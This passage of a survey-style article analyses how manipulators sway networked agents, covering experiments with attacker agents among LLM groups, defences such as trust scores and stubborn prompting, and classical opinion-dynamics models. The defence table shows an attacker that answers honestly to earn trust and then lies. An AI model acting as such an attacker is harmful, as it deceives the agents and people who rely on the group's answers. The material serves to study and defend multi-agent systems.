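These success rates resemble the theoretical shares of 0.58, 0.31 and 0.23 but measure something different. The shares include the attacker, while the success rates exclude it. More importantly, a share describes how far beliefs move, while a success rate measures how often answers change. An agent that starts out sure of the right answer switches to the attacker's only if the attacker's share in its belief exceeds one half. An agent that starts with a belief of 0.6 in the right answer and 0.1 in the attacker's switches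 at one third. A small difference in share can therefore change every agent's answer, and a large one may change none. The susceptibility of 0.5 used to calculate the shares is also only illustrative. The experiment supports only the ranking of the three positions, which held across the model families.

### Three defences and their costs

The formulas suggest adding ordinary agents, raising their attachment, or lowering the weight they give the attacker. Abedini and colleagues tried all three.

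Going from four to eight agents generally lowered the attacker's success rate, but it helped least when the attacker was the hub. In theory, adding agents should not protect an ordinary leaf from a hub attacker at all, because the leaf's belief does not depend on how many other leaves there are. Every extra agent also adds computing time.

One study prompted ordinary agents to be more stubborn, to strengthen their attachment to their initial views, and also varied how persuasive they were. Persuasiveness made the most consistent difference, and combining the two worked best for most models. Ministral-3-14B stayed highly vulnerable under every prompt. The drawback is that stubborn agents learn less from one another. In a complete network without an attacker, a susceptibility of 0.5 leaves half of every initial disagreement in place, and a stubborn member who is wrong pulls the others towards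 the mistake.

The third defence lowers the weight given to the attacker. The system's owner occasionally asks questions with known answers, uses the replies to give each agent a trust score, and attaches that score to the agent's messages. The prompts tell agents to follow their most trusted contacts. In the warm-up version, ten questions at the start set the scores permanently. In the random-check version, the owner updates the scores on a random fifth of the questions. Abedini and colleagues also tested an attacker that answers the warm-up questions honestly and then starts lying. The table shows success rates averaged over the three positions and both tasks.

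| Model | No defence | Warm-up | Random checks | Warm-up, honest-first attacker | Warm-up plus checks, honest-first attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

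The warm-up worked for every model against a simple attacker, but it was far worse than no defence against one that earned trust first, because the owner was then vouching for the attacker. The combination left three of the five models more vulnerable than they were with no defence, although Abedini and colleagues present it as an effective countermeasure. It also needs an owner who knows some of the right answers, which a group debating an open question does not have. The hub formula does not contain $w$, so in theory lowering trust does not help a leaf that has nobody else to listen to.

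### Whether these agents hold on to their initial views

An experiment in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) makes the good fit harder to interpret. Sayed, who co-wrote the attainability theorem, also co-wrote this paper. Twenty agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. Each agent's prompt set its starting stance and how much weight it should give its own opinion, and a second model scored the messages.

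The agents usually came to agree, but not on the opinion the averaging rule predicted. The rule's predictions had a root-mean-square error of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. They matched the final stance (for, neutral or against) 32% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Groups tended to turn against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism even when most members had started on the other side. However, the time that disagreement took to halve closely matched the value calculated from the second-largest eigenvalue of the graph's weight matrix.

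Abedini and colleagues contrast this failure with their own model's success. But attachment to an assigned starting stance cannot explain Yazici and colleagues' result, since it would make the outcome depend more on where agents start, and the outcome barely depended on that. A pull towards an opinion that all copies of a model share would explain it. $p^*$ plays this role for Singh and colleagues' forgetful agents. Abedini and colleagues allow for such a pull by letting an agent's "innate belief" include the bias it acquired in training.

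In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) distinguished agents' pull towards their own initial views from a pull towards a single opinion for each LLM and topic. They ran groups of 30 agents on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control, and fitted opinion models with and without each pull. The weight on the initial view never exceeded 0.04, although the prompts kept reminding agents of their assigned stance. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, which includes the pull towards initial views, predicted new runs no better than plain averaging. Adding the pull towards a single opinion for each LLM and topic cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%.

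The weights that Probine and colleagues fitted imply that if an agent's only contact were a fixed source, that source would get between 1% (Llama 3.1 on gun control) and 49% (Gemma 3 on the same topic) of the weight. Most of the rest would go to the model's own opinion. Such agents can be hard for an outsider to move, but they defend the view they got from training rather than the one they were given. The researchers caution that the fitted pull toward the model's own opinion may also reflect their prompts and how they measured opinions, and none of their groups contained an attacker.

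Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, give a reason to discount high $R^2$ values. Beliefs often change little from one round to the next, so even a model that predicts no change can score well. They therefore scored models on how well they predicted the changes. In their experiment, groups of three agents in a ring, each hearing one other, diagnosed diseases from symptoms over five rounds. On held-out runs, the Friedkin-Johnsen model explained only 4% to 12% of the variation in the changes, about the same as plain averaging. Abedini and colleagues' prediction test may have the same weakness, since they predicted only the last three rounds and note that their groups usually settle in fewer than ten.

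In 77% of the Llama 3.1 runs, at least one agent's probability for the correct disease also rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value of any agent. Neither averaging nor attachment to initial views can produce this. Fitting a hidden anchor for each agent raised the explained variation to 44% for Llama but made predictions much worse for gpt-oss-20b, so the anchor is not a general law either.

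*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) finds more support for the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Most of its agents largely follow the model, with Mistral Large as the exception. However, the prompts invited agents to consider their initial beliefs, and the agents still gave more than 80% of the weight to the discussion.

Akbar and colleagues used the newest models in any of these tests, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Final beliefs in their groups matched the Friedkin-Johnsen predictions with an $R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.99. A program outside the language model stored each belief and updated it by a rule with attachment built in, so this is not a replication. It does show that a designer can impose attachment instead of relying on a prompt to produce it. When Akbar and colleagues set attachment close to zero, groups that started at an average of 0.50 ended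 at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. Small errors in how the models worded or read opinions were all in the same direction and accumulated.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, goes furthest in rejecting averaging models. He measured how eight small open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, revise a stated probability after hearing one other opinion. When the two opinions differed by at least 0.30, between 5% and 24% of the revisions moved away from the other opinion, which cannot happen in an averaging model with positive weights. In real groups of twelve agents, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. Those groups had no fixed sources, so the experiment did not test whether an attacker's position matters.

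Independent evidence supports the hub's advantage. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) replaced selected answers in five-agent groups of Qwen and Gemma models with prepared biased ones. The agents were predicting people's income, reoffending or return to hospital. In a star network, replacing the central agent's answer changed more of the other agents' decisions than replacing a peripheral agent's. The altered agents then answered normally again, so the experiment measured the effect of a temporary error, not the influence of a permanently biased agent. Chains and cycles were affected most, and complete and partly connected networks least. Some models moved away from the injected bias instead of adopting it.

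## Whether large networks dilute a manipulator

The groups in those experiments had at most thirty agents. Larger populations are safer from a manipulator who averages opinions like everyone else, because each member has less influence, but this protection is much weaker against one who gives others' opinions little weight.

### The influence vector

In a strongly connected network, the influence vector lists the weight of each agent's initial belief in the consensus. The weights add up to one. If $u_j$ is agent $j$'s weight, then

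$$u_j = \sum_i u_i\, w_{ij},$$

so an agent is influential if influential agents trust it. For French's three agents, the weights are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, which is why beliefs of 1, 0.4 and 0.1 settle at about 0.49.

Golub and Jackson use this vector to study large societies of averaging agents, where each agent starts with an independent estimate that is noisy but right on average. They prove that the consensus approaches the truth as the society grows if and only if the largest influence weight goes to zero. If one agent keeps a tenth of the influence, a tenth of its error stays in the consensus no matter how many others join.

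The same condition limits a member who lies about its initial belief. If beliefs lie between 0 and 1, the lie can move the consensus by at most the liar's influence weight. In a fully connected group of 101 agents with equal weights, that limit is 1/101. But influence weights add up, so if 1% of such a group coordinate their lies, they control 1% of the consensus, however large the group is.

When listening is mutual and agents weigh their contacts equally, an agent's influence is proportional to its number of contacts, and only disproportionate popularity can keep the group from learning the truth. For example, if everyone has ten friends and also talks to one very sociable person, that person has 1/12 of the total influence whether the society has a hundred members or a hundred million.

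With unequal weights, a group can be the obstacle. Golub and Jackson call a group prominent if everyone outside it gives it some attention, directly or through others. They prove that a society never becomes reliably right, however large, if a group of bounded size keeps at least a fixed fraction of everyone's attention. *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect* (2019) defines prominence more broadly, to include groups that grow with the society but make up a vanishing fraction of it, such as one that grows from a thousand accounts among a million people to ten thousand among a hundred million.

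A society without such a group can still fail to learn the truth. Suppose agents stand in a line and each gives 0.9 of its weight to the neighbour on its left and 0.1 to the neighbour on its right. The first agent, with nobody on its left, gives that 0.9 to itself. In a long line it has 8/9 of the influence, although only one other agent hears it directly. Golub and Jackson therefore need two conditions to guarantee that a large society learns the truth. No small group may receive vastly more attention than it gives, and groups above a certain size must give some minimum of attention to society at large.

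These conditions assume that agents talk repeatedly. In *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017), agents instead act one after another, and later agents observe earlier ones. Society again learns the truth only if no agent has undue influence, but most natural networks don't meet this condition because the order of acting gives some agents too much influence.

### A member that barely listens

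Listening less gives a manipulator more influence, as it did for the attacker paired with one honest agent. Take a fully connected group of $n$ agents in which ordinary members weigh all $n$ beliefs equally, their own included. Agent 1 does this with only a fraction $d$ of its weight and keeps the rest on its own current belief. The equation for the influence vector then gives

$$u_1\, d\,\frac{n-1}{n} = (1-u_1)\,\frac1n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u_1 = \frac{1}{d(n-1)+1}.$$

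| Fraction $d$ of its weight that agent 1 shares with the group | Agent 1's influence among 101 agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/101 |
| 0.1 | 1/11 |
| 0.01 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 |

At $d=0$, agent 1 is a single fixed source, and everyone ends up adopting its opinion. When $d$ is just above zero, the theorem about vanishing influence applies again, but it only helps very large groups. At $d = 0.0001$, a group needs about 90,000 members to reduce agent 1's influence to a tenth.

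The calculation doesn't depend on the group being fully connected. Suppose every other member gives the manipulator a weight of $b$, and the manipulator gives the others a total weight of $o$. Its influence is then

$$u = \frac{b}{b+o},$$

whatever the links among the others. A celebrity who gets 1% of everyone's attention and gives back 0.1% has 91% of the influence in a society of any size. Size helps only if it lowers $b$ relative to $o$. Golub and Jackson find the same in a star network, where a hub loses its influence as the society grows only if its followers' attention to it shrinks faster than its attention to them.

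Size can still delay manipulation, as it does in any fully connected group. If a million members start at 0 and each gives a millionth of its attention to a manipulator who holds 1, nobody's belief can exceed 0.00003 after 30 rounds, even if the manipulator never listens to anyone else. For the celebrity with 1% of everyone's attention, the limit is 0.26.

### Forceful agents

*Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi, 2009) models manipulators as "forceful" agents, who only occasionally update their own beliefs. Agents meet in random pairs. When two ordinary agents meet, both usually move to the average of their beliefs. When an agent approaches a forceful agent, it may move halfway or more towards the forceful agent's belief while the forceful agent doesn't move at all.

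Because everyone listens at least sometimes, the whole society reaches a consensus, though its value depends on the chance order of the meetings. Without forceful agents, each meeting leaves the average belief unchanged, so the consensus is exactly the average of the initial beliefs, which the model treats as the truth. To measure forcefulness, take each ordered pair of agents and multiply the chance that the first approaches the second by the chance that the second then acts forcefully. Let $F$ be the sum of these products. Then

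$$\bigl|\text{expected consensus} - \text{true average}\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{F}{2n\,(1-\delta)}\;\max_i |x_i(0)|.$$

The number $\delta$ measures how slowly disagreement would shrink from one meeting to the next if no agents were forceful. It is closer to 1 when some agents are many steps apart or some linked pairs seldom meet, so the bound is weaker in networks with bottlenecks. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that in a well-connected society, other people's views moderate a forceful agent before its own views have spread. By contrast, a forceful agent in a closed circle mostly hears from people it has already influenced.

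They conclude that a fixed number of forceful agents with limited total influence lose their effect in large networks that stay well connected as they grow. Their argument has a gap because it assumes that disagreement shrinks by at least the same fraction per meeting in networks of every size. Only two agents meet at a time, so in a network of $n$ agents that fraction is at most $1/(n-1)$. The bound therefore never falls much below $F/2$, however large the network.

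The conclusion can still be right. Take a fully connected group of 101 agents in which one agent starts with a belief of 1 and the others start at 0. That agent keeps its belief when others approach it but averages normally in meetings it starts, while the others always move halfway to its belief when they meet it. Its influence is $2/(n+1)$ in a group of $n$ agents, or about 2% here, which is twice an ordinary member's. It moves the expected consensus about 0.01 above the true average, while the bound is 0.5. If it also breaks off 99% of the meetings it starts, so that neither side updates, its influence rises to one half.

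A bottleneck between two clusters can give one cluster more influence at the other's expense, as another of their examples shows. Agents 1, 2 and 3 form one cluster, agents 4, 5 and 6 form another, and the only link between the clusters joins agents 3 and 4. If agent 3 is forceful in half of the meetings that agent 4 starts, each member of agent 3's cluster has 25% more influence than it would otherwise have, and each member of the other cluster has 25% less, so agent 3's cluster has 62.5% of the total. If the only forceful agent instead influences someone within its own cluster, the other four agents each keep exactly one sixth of the total.

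Their general formula for such bridges implies that the 62.5% stays the same if both clusters grow equally, so that growth does not dilute the effect of a one-sided bridge between two communities. The forceful agent's whole community shares the gain, because the agent listens to it. The agent's own influence still shrinks as the community grows.

### Rival sources in a well-mixed network

The fixed sources' shares of influence over each agent add up to one at any population size, so growth can only change how evenly that influence is spread. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010) prove in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* that in many large networks, these shares are nearly the same for almost every ordinary agent.

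Their proof uses the random walk from listener to source. A network's mixing time is the number of steps after which the walker's position hardly depends on where it started. If the walker usually takes much longer than this to reach a source, its starting point has almost no effect on which source it reaches. Suppose that all agents have the same number of contacts, and let $z$ be the mixing time multiplied by the sources' fraction of the population. The fraction of agents whose average belief differs from a common value by more than $\epsilon$ times the gap between the most extreme sources is at most

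$$\frac{z}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{e^2}{z}.$$

With two sources among 20,000 agents and a mixing time of 10 steps, $z$ is 0.001. At most 9% of agents can then differ from the common value by more than a tenth of the gap between the two sources.

If the sources are not too numerous or too popular, the result holds for several standard models of large networks, including purely random networks, networks in which a few agents have very many contacts, and "small worlds" of local clusters with some long-range shortcuts. In a random network, for instance, the number of sources must grow more slowly than $n/\log n$. In simulations of networks in which newcomers prefer popular contacts, beliefs converge on a common value faster when the two sources are little-known newcomers than when they are the best-connected founders.

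Agents in such a network gain little from being far from a manipulator, because almost everyone gets the same mixture of the sources' opinions. On a line, by contrast, an agent's distance from each source always matters. A larger network can also divide communities more sharply. Acemoglu and colleagues join two fully connected groups by a single link and put one source in each. With 12 agents, most members of a group end up with 0.9 of their belief coming from their own group's source. With 1,000 agents, that share rises to 0.998.

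Influence is also near-equal only on average over time. Agents in this model meet one person at a time, so their beliefs never settle when there are two rival sources. If an agent hears only the two sources, equally often, and moves halfway to whichever it meets, its belief averages 0.5 but at any given moment is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A society in which everyone has the same average belief could therefore still be deeply divided on election day.

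### A manipulator who supplies the news

A manipulator can act from outside the network. In *When is Society Susceptible to Manipulation?*, Mostagir, Ozdaglar and Siderius consider a principal, such as a firm or a government, that wants people to believe something false, for example that a safe vaccine is dangerous. People receive genuine news that tends to point to the truth. For a fixed cost per person, the principal can mix in misleading reports that the recipient can't tell apart from the genuine ones. It sends enough of them that a recipient who relied on the news alone would become certain of the falsehood.

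Each ordinary agent gives a weight of $\theta$ to what the news has taught it and the rest to its contacts. Let $g_i$ be 1 if the principal targets agent $i$ and 0 otherwise. The agent's long-run belief in the falsehood is then

$$x_i = \theta_i\, g_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j.$$

This model has the same form as the Friedkin-Johnsen model, except that agents are attached to what they learn from the news instead of their initial views. Attachment protected agents there because a manipulator could not change their initial views. Here, attachment lets a manipulator influence agents through the news. Some agents are informed, meaning they know the truth and never change their minds. They are fixed sources whose belief in the falsehood is always 0.

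Mostagir and colleagues call a network impervious if even the principal's best strategy leads nobody to choose wrongly. In a fully connected network where agents give their own news the same weight as each person's opinion, $m$ informed agents limit everyone's belief in the falsehood to $1/(m+1)$, even if the principal targets all the others. If people refuse the vaccine only when they think it more likely dangerous than safe, one informed agent is enough to make a network of a million people impervious. That agent can protect so many people for the same reason that a bot could mislead them. If the principal also ran $k$ bots, the limit would rise to $(k+1)/(k+1+m)$, and the network would need at least $k+1$ informed agents to stay impervious.

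The result depends on agents splitting their attention equally among everyone, so that they pay less attention to their own news as the network grows. If they keep a fixed weight of 0.1 on their own news, a fully connected society needs informed agents to make up about 11% of its population. A fixed number of informed agents is therefore also diluted, and becomes useless as the society grows.

Mostagir and colleagues prove that societies with an intermediate $\theta$ are the easiest to manipulate. Suppose 1% of a large, fully connected society is informed, and people refuse the vaccine once they give danger a probability above 20%:

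- With $\theta = 0.001$, the principal fails even if it targets everyone, because belief in the danger stops at 9%.
- With $\theta = 0.1$, it needs to target only about a quarter of the ordinary agents, who persuade the rest.
- With $\theta = 0.9$, it has to target every agent it wants to win over, which may cost more than it is worth.

Scepticism about the news does not always protect an agent from misinformation. An agent that discounts its own news relies more on its contacts, and if they still trust their own news, it absorbs the misinformation from them.

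### Where informed agents must sit

If every ordinary agent has the same number $c$ of informed contacts and weighs its news and each contact equally, its belief in the falsehood is at most $1/(1+c)$, whatever the size of the society. This limit is one half with one informed contact and one fifth with four. Mostagir and colleagues prove a condition of this kind for networks in which all positions are alike and the informed agents are evenly placed.

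Homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate with one another, makes manipulation easier because it leaves ordinary agents with fewer informed contacts. Suppose that half of a society is informed and everyone has 20 contacts. If people mix at random, an ordinary agent has about 10 informed contacts, and its belief in the falsehood stays at about 9%. If 19 of each person's 20 contacts are of their own kind, that belief is 50%, and if all 20 are, it is 100%. Mostagir and colleagues describe an extreme case with two equally large groups, one fully informed and the other uninformed. Everyone is linked to everyone else in their own group, and a single link joins the groups. The principal can still manipulate the uninformed half as the network grows, although any two people are at most three steps apart.

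A direct link to an informed agent does little to protect someone whose other contacts are all exposed. Suppose 99 ordinary agents all talk to one another, and one of them also talks to an informed agent. If the principal targets all 99, belief in the falsehood reaches 98% for the agent with the link and 99% for the others. If the informed agent instead talks to all 99, their belief in the falsehood reaches only 50%.

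Informed agents protect the most people when they are spread out among the uninformed. Suppose agents form a ring in which each hears only the one before it. If agents give half their weight to their own news, belief in the falsehood is 50% one step after an informed agent and 75% two steps after. Keeping everyone at or below 50% therefore requires informing half the population, in alternating positions. If agents give their own news a weight of only $1/(n+1)$, two informed agents on opposite sides of a large ring protect everybody. If the two are next to each other, roughly the last 30% of the ring still adopts the falsehood.

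In a star network whose outer agents rely almost entirely on the hub, one informed agent is enough at the hub, but two are needed at the edge. When the outer agents give half their weight to their own news, even an informed hub can only hold them at 50%. The number of informed agents needed at the edge then grows with the network, because each gets only a small part of the hub's attention.

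## Updating rules under which structure stops a manipulator

Under the averaging rule, a contact pulls harder on an agent the further apart their beliefs are. Mei, Bullo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics* that this growing pull is why "social groups have no resistance to opinion manipulation" in averaging models. If agents ignore small differences in belief, or limit the pull of distant opinions, the network can permanently contain a single source's influence, even in a finite population.

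### Ignoring small differences

Amir and colleagues give each agent a small tolerance, $\varepsilon$. The agent compares its belief $x$ with the average $y$ of its contacts' beliefs. If the two differ by no more than $\varepsilon$, it keeps its belief. Otherwise it moves towards $y$ and stops as soon as it is within $\varepsilon$:

$$x_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } |x-y| \le \varepsilon \\ y+\varepsilon & \text{if } x > y+\varepsilon \\ y-\varepsilon & \text{if } x < y-\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

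(Their $x$ is the agent's belief from two rounds earlier, a technical choice that doesn't affect the examples here.)

Put a bot that holds 1 on a line of agents who all start at 0 and have a tolerance of 0.01. An agent that moves at all ends exactly 0.01 below the average of its two neighbours, so the agent $k$ steps from the bot satisfies

$$x_k = \tfrac12\,(x_{k-1} + x_{k+1}) - 0.01.$$

The solution is $x_k = 0.01\,(10-k)^2$, which gives 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and so on down to 0.01 for the ninth agent. The tenth agent's neighbours end at 0.01 and 0. Their average, 0.005, is within the tolerance, so the tenth agent and everyone beyond it stay at 0. The bot moves only the nine nearest agents on each side, whereas under pure averaging it would bring every agent on a finite line to 1. With a tolerance a hundred times smaller, it would move 99 on each side.

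Amir and colleagues prove a similar limit for many other networks. Suppose every agent starts with a noisy estimate of some true value, the errors are independent and have mean zero, and no agent has more than a fixed number of contacts. Then for any desired accuracy and any probability below 1, there are a tolerance and a radius $R$ such that every agent with no bot within $R$ steps ends up that close to the truth with at least that probability. The radius does not depend on the size of the network. Bots gain nothing by changing their message over time, because their effect always lies between that of a bot stuck at the highest belief and that of a bot stuck at the lowest.

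The proof tracks energy, which is essentially the sum of the squared differences between linked agents' beliefs. When an agent moves a distance $d$ to its contacts' average, the energy falls in proportion to $d^2$. Tiny moves use up almost none of it, so an agent can drift any distance in small enough steps. With a tolerance, each move uses up energy at least in proportion to $d$. A thousand steps of 0.001 use up 0.001 per contact under averaging and 0.021 with a tolerance of 0.01. Since the energy around any agent is limited, its belief can only move so far in total. Beliefs therefore freeze before a bot's influence, which travels one link per round, can spread beyond a certain number of links.

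In an infinite network the total energy is infinite, so Amir and colleagues give less weight to links further from the agent they are studying. Their argument requires the weight to fall only slightly with each step, so the weighted sum is finite only if the number of agents within $r$ steps grows slowly with $r$. Their theorem requires that number to be below $e^{r^\alpha}$ for every positive $\alpha$ once $r$ is large enough. A line has 41 agents within 20 steps of any agent and a square grid has 841, and both meet the condition. A branching tree in which everyone has three contacts has more than three million, and does not.

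This condition is a serious restriction for social networks. *Contagion* (Morris, 2000) cites Stanley Milgram's finding that two randomly chosen Americans were typically five acquaintances apart. If the 200 million Americans of the time had stood in a circle, each knowing the 250 people on either side, the typical distance would have been 200,000. A theorem that protects only people more than 20 steps from the manipulator would therefore cover almost everyone in the circle but nobody in the network Milgram described. *Contagion* also cites a study of schoolchildren in which the number of people reached grew much more slowly through best friends than through seventh and eighth best friends, so the theorem is more plausible where people listen mainly to those closest to them.

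Amir and colleagues say that their results don't apply to trees or small-world networks. A tolerance may still help there. In the tree where each agent has three contacts, if everyone starts at 0 with a tolerance of 0.01, a bot at 1 moves agents one to four steps away to about 0.44, 0.17, 0.05 and 0.01, and nobody further out moves. The bot's influence doesn't reach as far as on the line, but it moves more people, 45 instead of 18. The theorem has to cover the harder case in which agents start out disagreeing.

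When all members of a close-knit group hear the bot, distance can't protect them, but giving the bot little weight can. If each member gives the bot a weight of $c$ and the rest to fellow members, and all start at 0, they end at $1 - \varepsilon/c$ when $c$ is greater than $\varepsilon$ and never move otherwise. Under pure averaging, the bot's weight only affected how long capture took. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, a fully linked group of 100 who weigh the bot like any other contact stays at 0. A group of 50 moves to 0.5 and a group of five to 0.95, so the protection is weak for small groups.

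In 2025, Amir and colleagues published a new version of the paper, *Granular DeGroot dynamics*, whose main model is rounding. Agents' opinions must be multiples of $1/m$, and each agent moves to the multiple nearest its contacts' average, or stays put in a tie. If the agents on the line round to the nearest hundredth, the bot shifts the opinions of thirteen agents on each side. Rounding also removes any error of less than half a step in what agents hear. The tolerance rule still works with errors of up to 0.9 times the tolerance, even if every agent makes them.

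Under both rules, a finer grid or smaller tolerance lets honest agents get closer to the truth but also extends the bot's radius. A coarser grid or larger tolerance leaves honest disagreements unresolved. With a tolerance of 0.01, one stretch of the line at 0 and another at 1 can disagree forever with only thirteen agents between them, even though neither stretch contains a bot. Both rules limit each bot's radius separately, so enough bots can together reach the whole network. If every tenth agent on the line is a bot that holds 1, nobody ends below 0.75.

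### Majorities and cohesive groups

If beliefs can only be 0 or 1, rounding turns into majority rule, where an agent adopts whatever more than half of its contacts believe. Cohesive groups in the graph then protect their members. Morris defined these groups for a population choosing between two actions, such as an old convention (action 0) and a new one (action 1). Each agent switches to action 1 when at least a fraction $q$ of its contacts use it, and a group is $p$-cohesive if every member has at least a fraction $p$ of its contacts inside the group. In a group that uses action 0 and is more than $(1-q)$-cohesive, each member has less than a fraction $q$ of its contacts outside. No member can be the first to switch, so the whole group stays with action 0.

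Suppose five agents are all linked to one another and each has one outside contact. Four of each agent's five contacts are inside the group, so the group is 4/5-cohesive. If all five start at 0 and every outside contact is a bot that stays at 1, the five stay at 0 forever under majority rule, but under averaging they reach 0.89 after ten rounds and converge to 1.

Morris proves that only cohesive groups can stop a new action from spreading. For an infinite population with mutual links, he defines the contagion threshold as the largest $q$ at which the action can spread from some finite group to everyone. This threshold equals the smallest $p$ for which removing any finite group still leaves an infinite $(1-p)$-cohesive group. It is ½ on a line and ¼ on a square grid. If people live in regions of $m$ people and know everyone in their own region and one person in each of the two neighbouring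 regions, it is $1/(m+1)$.

The threshold is never above ½, and the argument for this also limits how many agents a bot can convert in a finite population. Suppose a bot that holds 1 has $d$ contacts, everyone else starts at 0, and ordinary agents' links are mutual. At first, $d$ links connect an agent at 1 to an agent at 0. An agent who switches under majority rule has more contacts at 1 than at 0, so the switch removes more of these links than it adds. The number of these links falls by at least one with each switch and can't go below zero, so the bot converts at most $d$ agents.

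The limit depends on the population agreeing at the start. If it is split, many agents may be one contact short of having a majority of contacts who share the bot's opinion. A bot could then change their opinions and set off further changes.

Slow neighbourhood growth has the opposite effect here from its effect with tolerance. Morris shows that when the number of people within $r$ steps grows slowly, and the network is reasonably uniform, the threshold is close to its maximum of ½, so new actions spread easily. An action that spreads fast soon reaches people who hardly know one another. Each sees only one contact using it, so it stops. Where friends of friends are usually friends, each new person sees several contacts using it. This doesn't contradict Amir and colleagues, because Morris's result concerns people who switch before half of their contacts have. Under strict majority rule, nothing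 spreads from a finite group to an infinite population, whatever the network.

### Following the median

Majority rule needs a yes-or-no question. For beliefs on a scale, Mei and colleagues replace the average with the weighted median. At each step, one agent chosen at random adopts the belief $x^*$, from among those it hears, for which

$$\sum_{j:\,x_j < x^*} w_{ij} \le \tfrac12 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{j:\,x_j > x^*} w_{ij} \le \tfrac12.$$

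If two beliefs qualify, the agent takes the one closer to its own.

The weighted-average and weighted-median rules can both be derived from the idea that people want to reduce the discomfort of disagreeing with others. If the discomfort grows with the square of the distance between two opinions, the best response is the weighted average. If it grows in proportion to the distance, the best response is the weighted median. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.3 to a contact with opinion 0.2, 0.3 to a contact with opinion 0.4, and 0.4 to a source with opinion 1. The average is 0.58 and the median is 0.4. If the scale has no upper end and the source moves to 100, the average rises to about 40 and the median stays at 0.4.

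Cohesive groups can also protect their members under the weighted-median rule. *Convergence, Consensus and Dissensus in the Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics* (2022) shows that if all members of such a group hold the same opinion, that opinion is each member's weighted median, so none of them ever changes it. The five agents with one outside contact each are therefore safe from the bot if they agree.

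If the members disagree, the bot has a little influence. Suppose five members start at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and weigh all contacts equally. Each member hears the other four and the bot, and adopts the third lowest of those five beliefs. Only the bot and the member who started at 0.5 can be above 0.4, so nobody ends above 0.4, whatever the bot says.

A source can have more influence under weighted-median updating than under averaging when an agent's other contacts are evenly split. If an agent gives weight 0.45 to a contact with opinion 0, 0.45 to a contact with opinion 1, and 0.1 to a source with opinion 0.7, it adopts 0.7, while averaging would take it to 0.52. An agent that gives a source more than half of its weight copies the source at once, while averaging would move it gradually.

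Many small sources can also reach that half together. *Convergence Analysis of Weighted Median Opinion Dynamics with Higher-Order Effects* (2026), which adds the influence of whole groups to the model, considers influencers who have no cohesive core but jointly hold more than half of every user's weight. If they all hold the same belief, every user adopts it. A manipulator who can't gain more influence with one account therefore has a reason to open more.

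Mei and colleagues tested the median on records of online experiments, none of which included a manipulator. In each group, six anonymous people guessed the number of dots in a picture or the proportion of a colour, saw all six answers, and guessed again, for three rounds. Mei and colleagues predicted each person's third answer from the whole group's second answers. Using the median instead of the average reduced the typical error by 46% for the dots, to about 7%, and by 50% for the colours. But six answers have two middle ones, and Mei and colleagues assumed that people took the one closer to their own. The median rule therefore predicts that the two people in the middle won't move, so some of its advantage may come from people who stick to their answers.

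Median updating has drawbacks even without a manipulator. Larger and more clustered groups are less likely to reach consensus, though Mei and colleagues count this as a realistic feature of the model. The median also wastes information. When many independent estimates have normally distributed errors, the variance of their median is about 57% higher than that of their average.

### Discarding extreme values

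Engineers who build networks of sensors or robots want the machines to agree on a value even if some of them are faulty or hacked. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) studies a rule that keeps the averaging but discards extreme values first. The rule is meant to protect each agent from up to $F$ misbehaving contacts. In every round, the agent discards the $F$ highest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$. It does the same with the $F$ lowest values below its own, then averages the remaining values with its own. An agent can apply the rule without knowing which contacts are misbehaving or what the network looks like.

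If no honest agent has more than $F$ lying contacts, a lie remains after trimming only if an honest belief is at least as extreme. Honest agents' beliefs therefore stay within the range of their initial beliefs on any network. The group of five with one outside contact each is again safe if all start at 0, because with $F=1$ each member discards the bot's 1 in every round.

Inside that range, a liar still has some influence, as LeBlanc and colleagues acknowledge. For example, in a fully linked group of four honest agents and a bot, with equal weights and $F=1$, two of the honest agents might start at 0 and two at 1. A bot that always says 1 then brings all four to 0.65, and one that always says 0 brings them to 0.35. Under averaging, the bot would have brought them to its own value. If the four had started in agreement, the bot couldn't have moved them.

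Whether honest agents agree depends on the network. LeBlanc and colleagues call a set of agents $r$-reachable if at least one member has $r$ or more contacts outside the set. A network is $r$-robust if, for every two non-empty sets that don't overlap, at least one is $r$-reachable. They prove that if no honest agent has more than $F$ lying contacts and the network is $(2F+1)$-robust, all honest agents converge to one belief.

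The number $2F+1$ comes from the worst case. Suppose the honest agents stayed divided, with one set holding the highest beliefs and another the lowest. One of these sets would have a member with $2F+1$ contacts outside it. Up to $F$ of those contacts could be lying, and the member could discard another $F$ in trimming, but at least one honest outside value would remain and move the member's belief away from its set's. LeBlanc and colleagues also construct $2F$-robust networks in which the honest agents fail to reach agreement.

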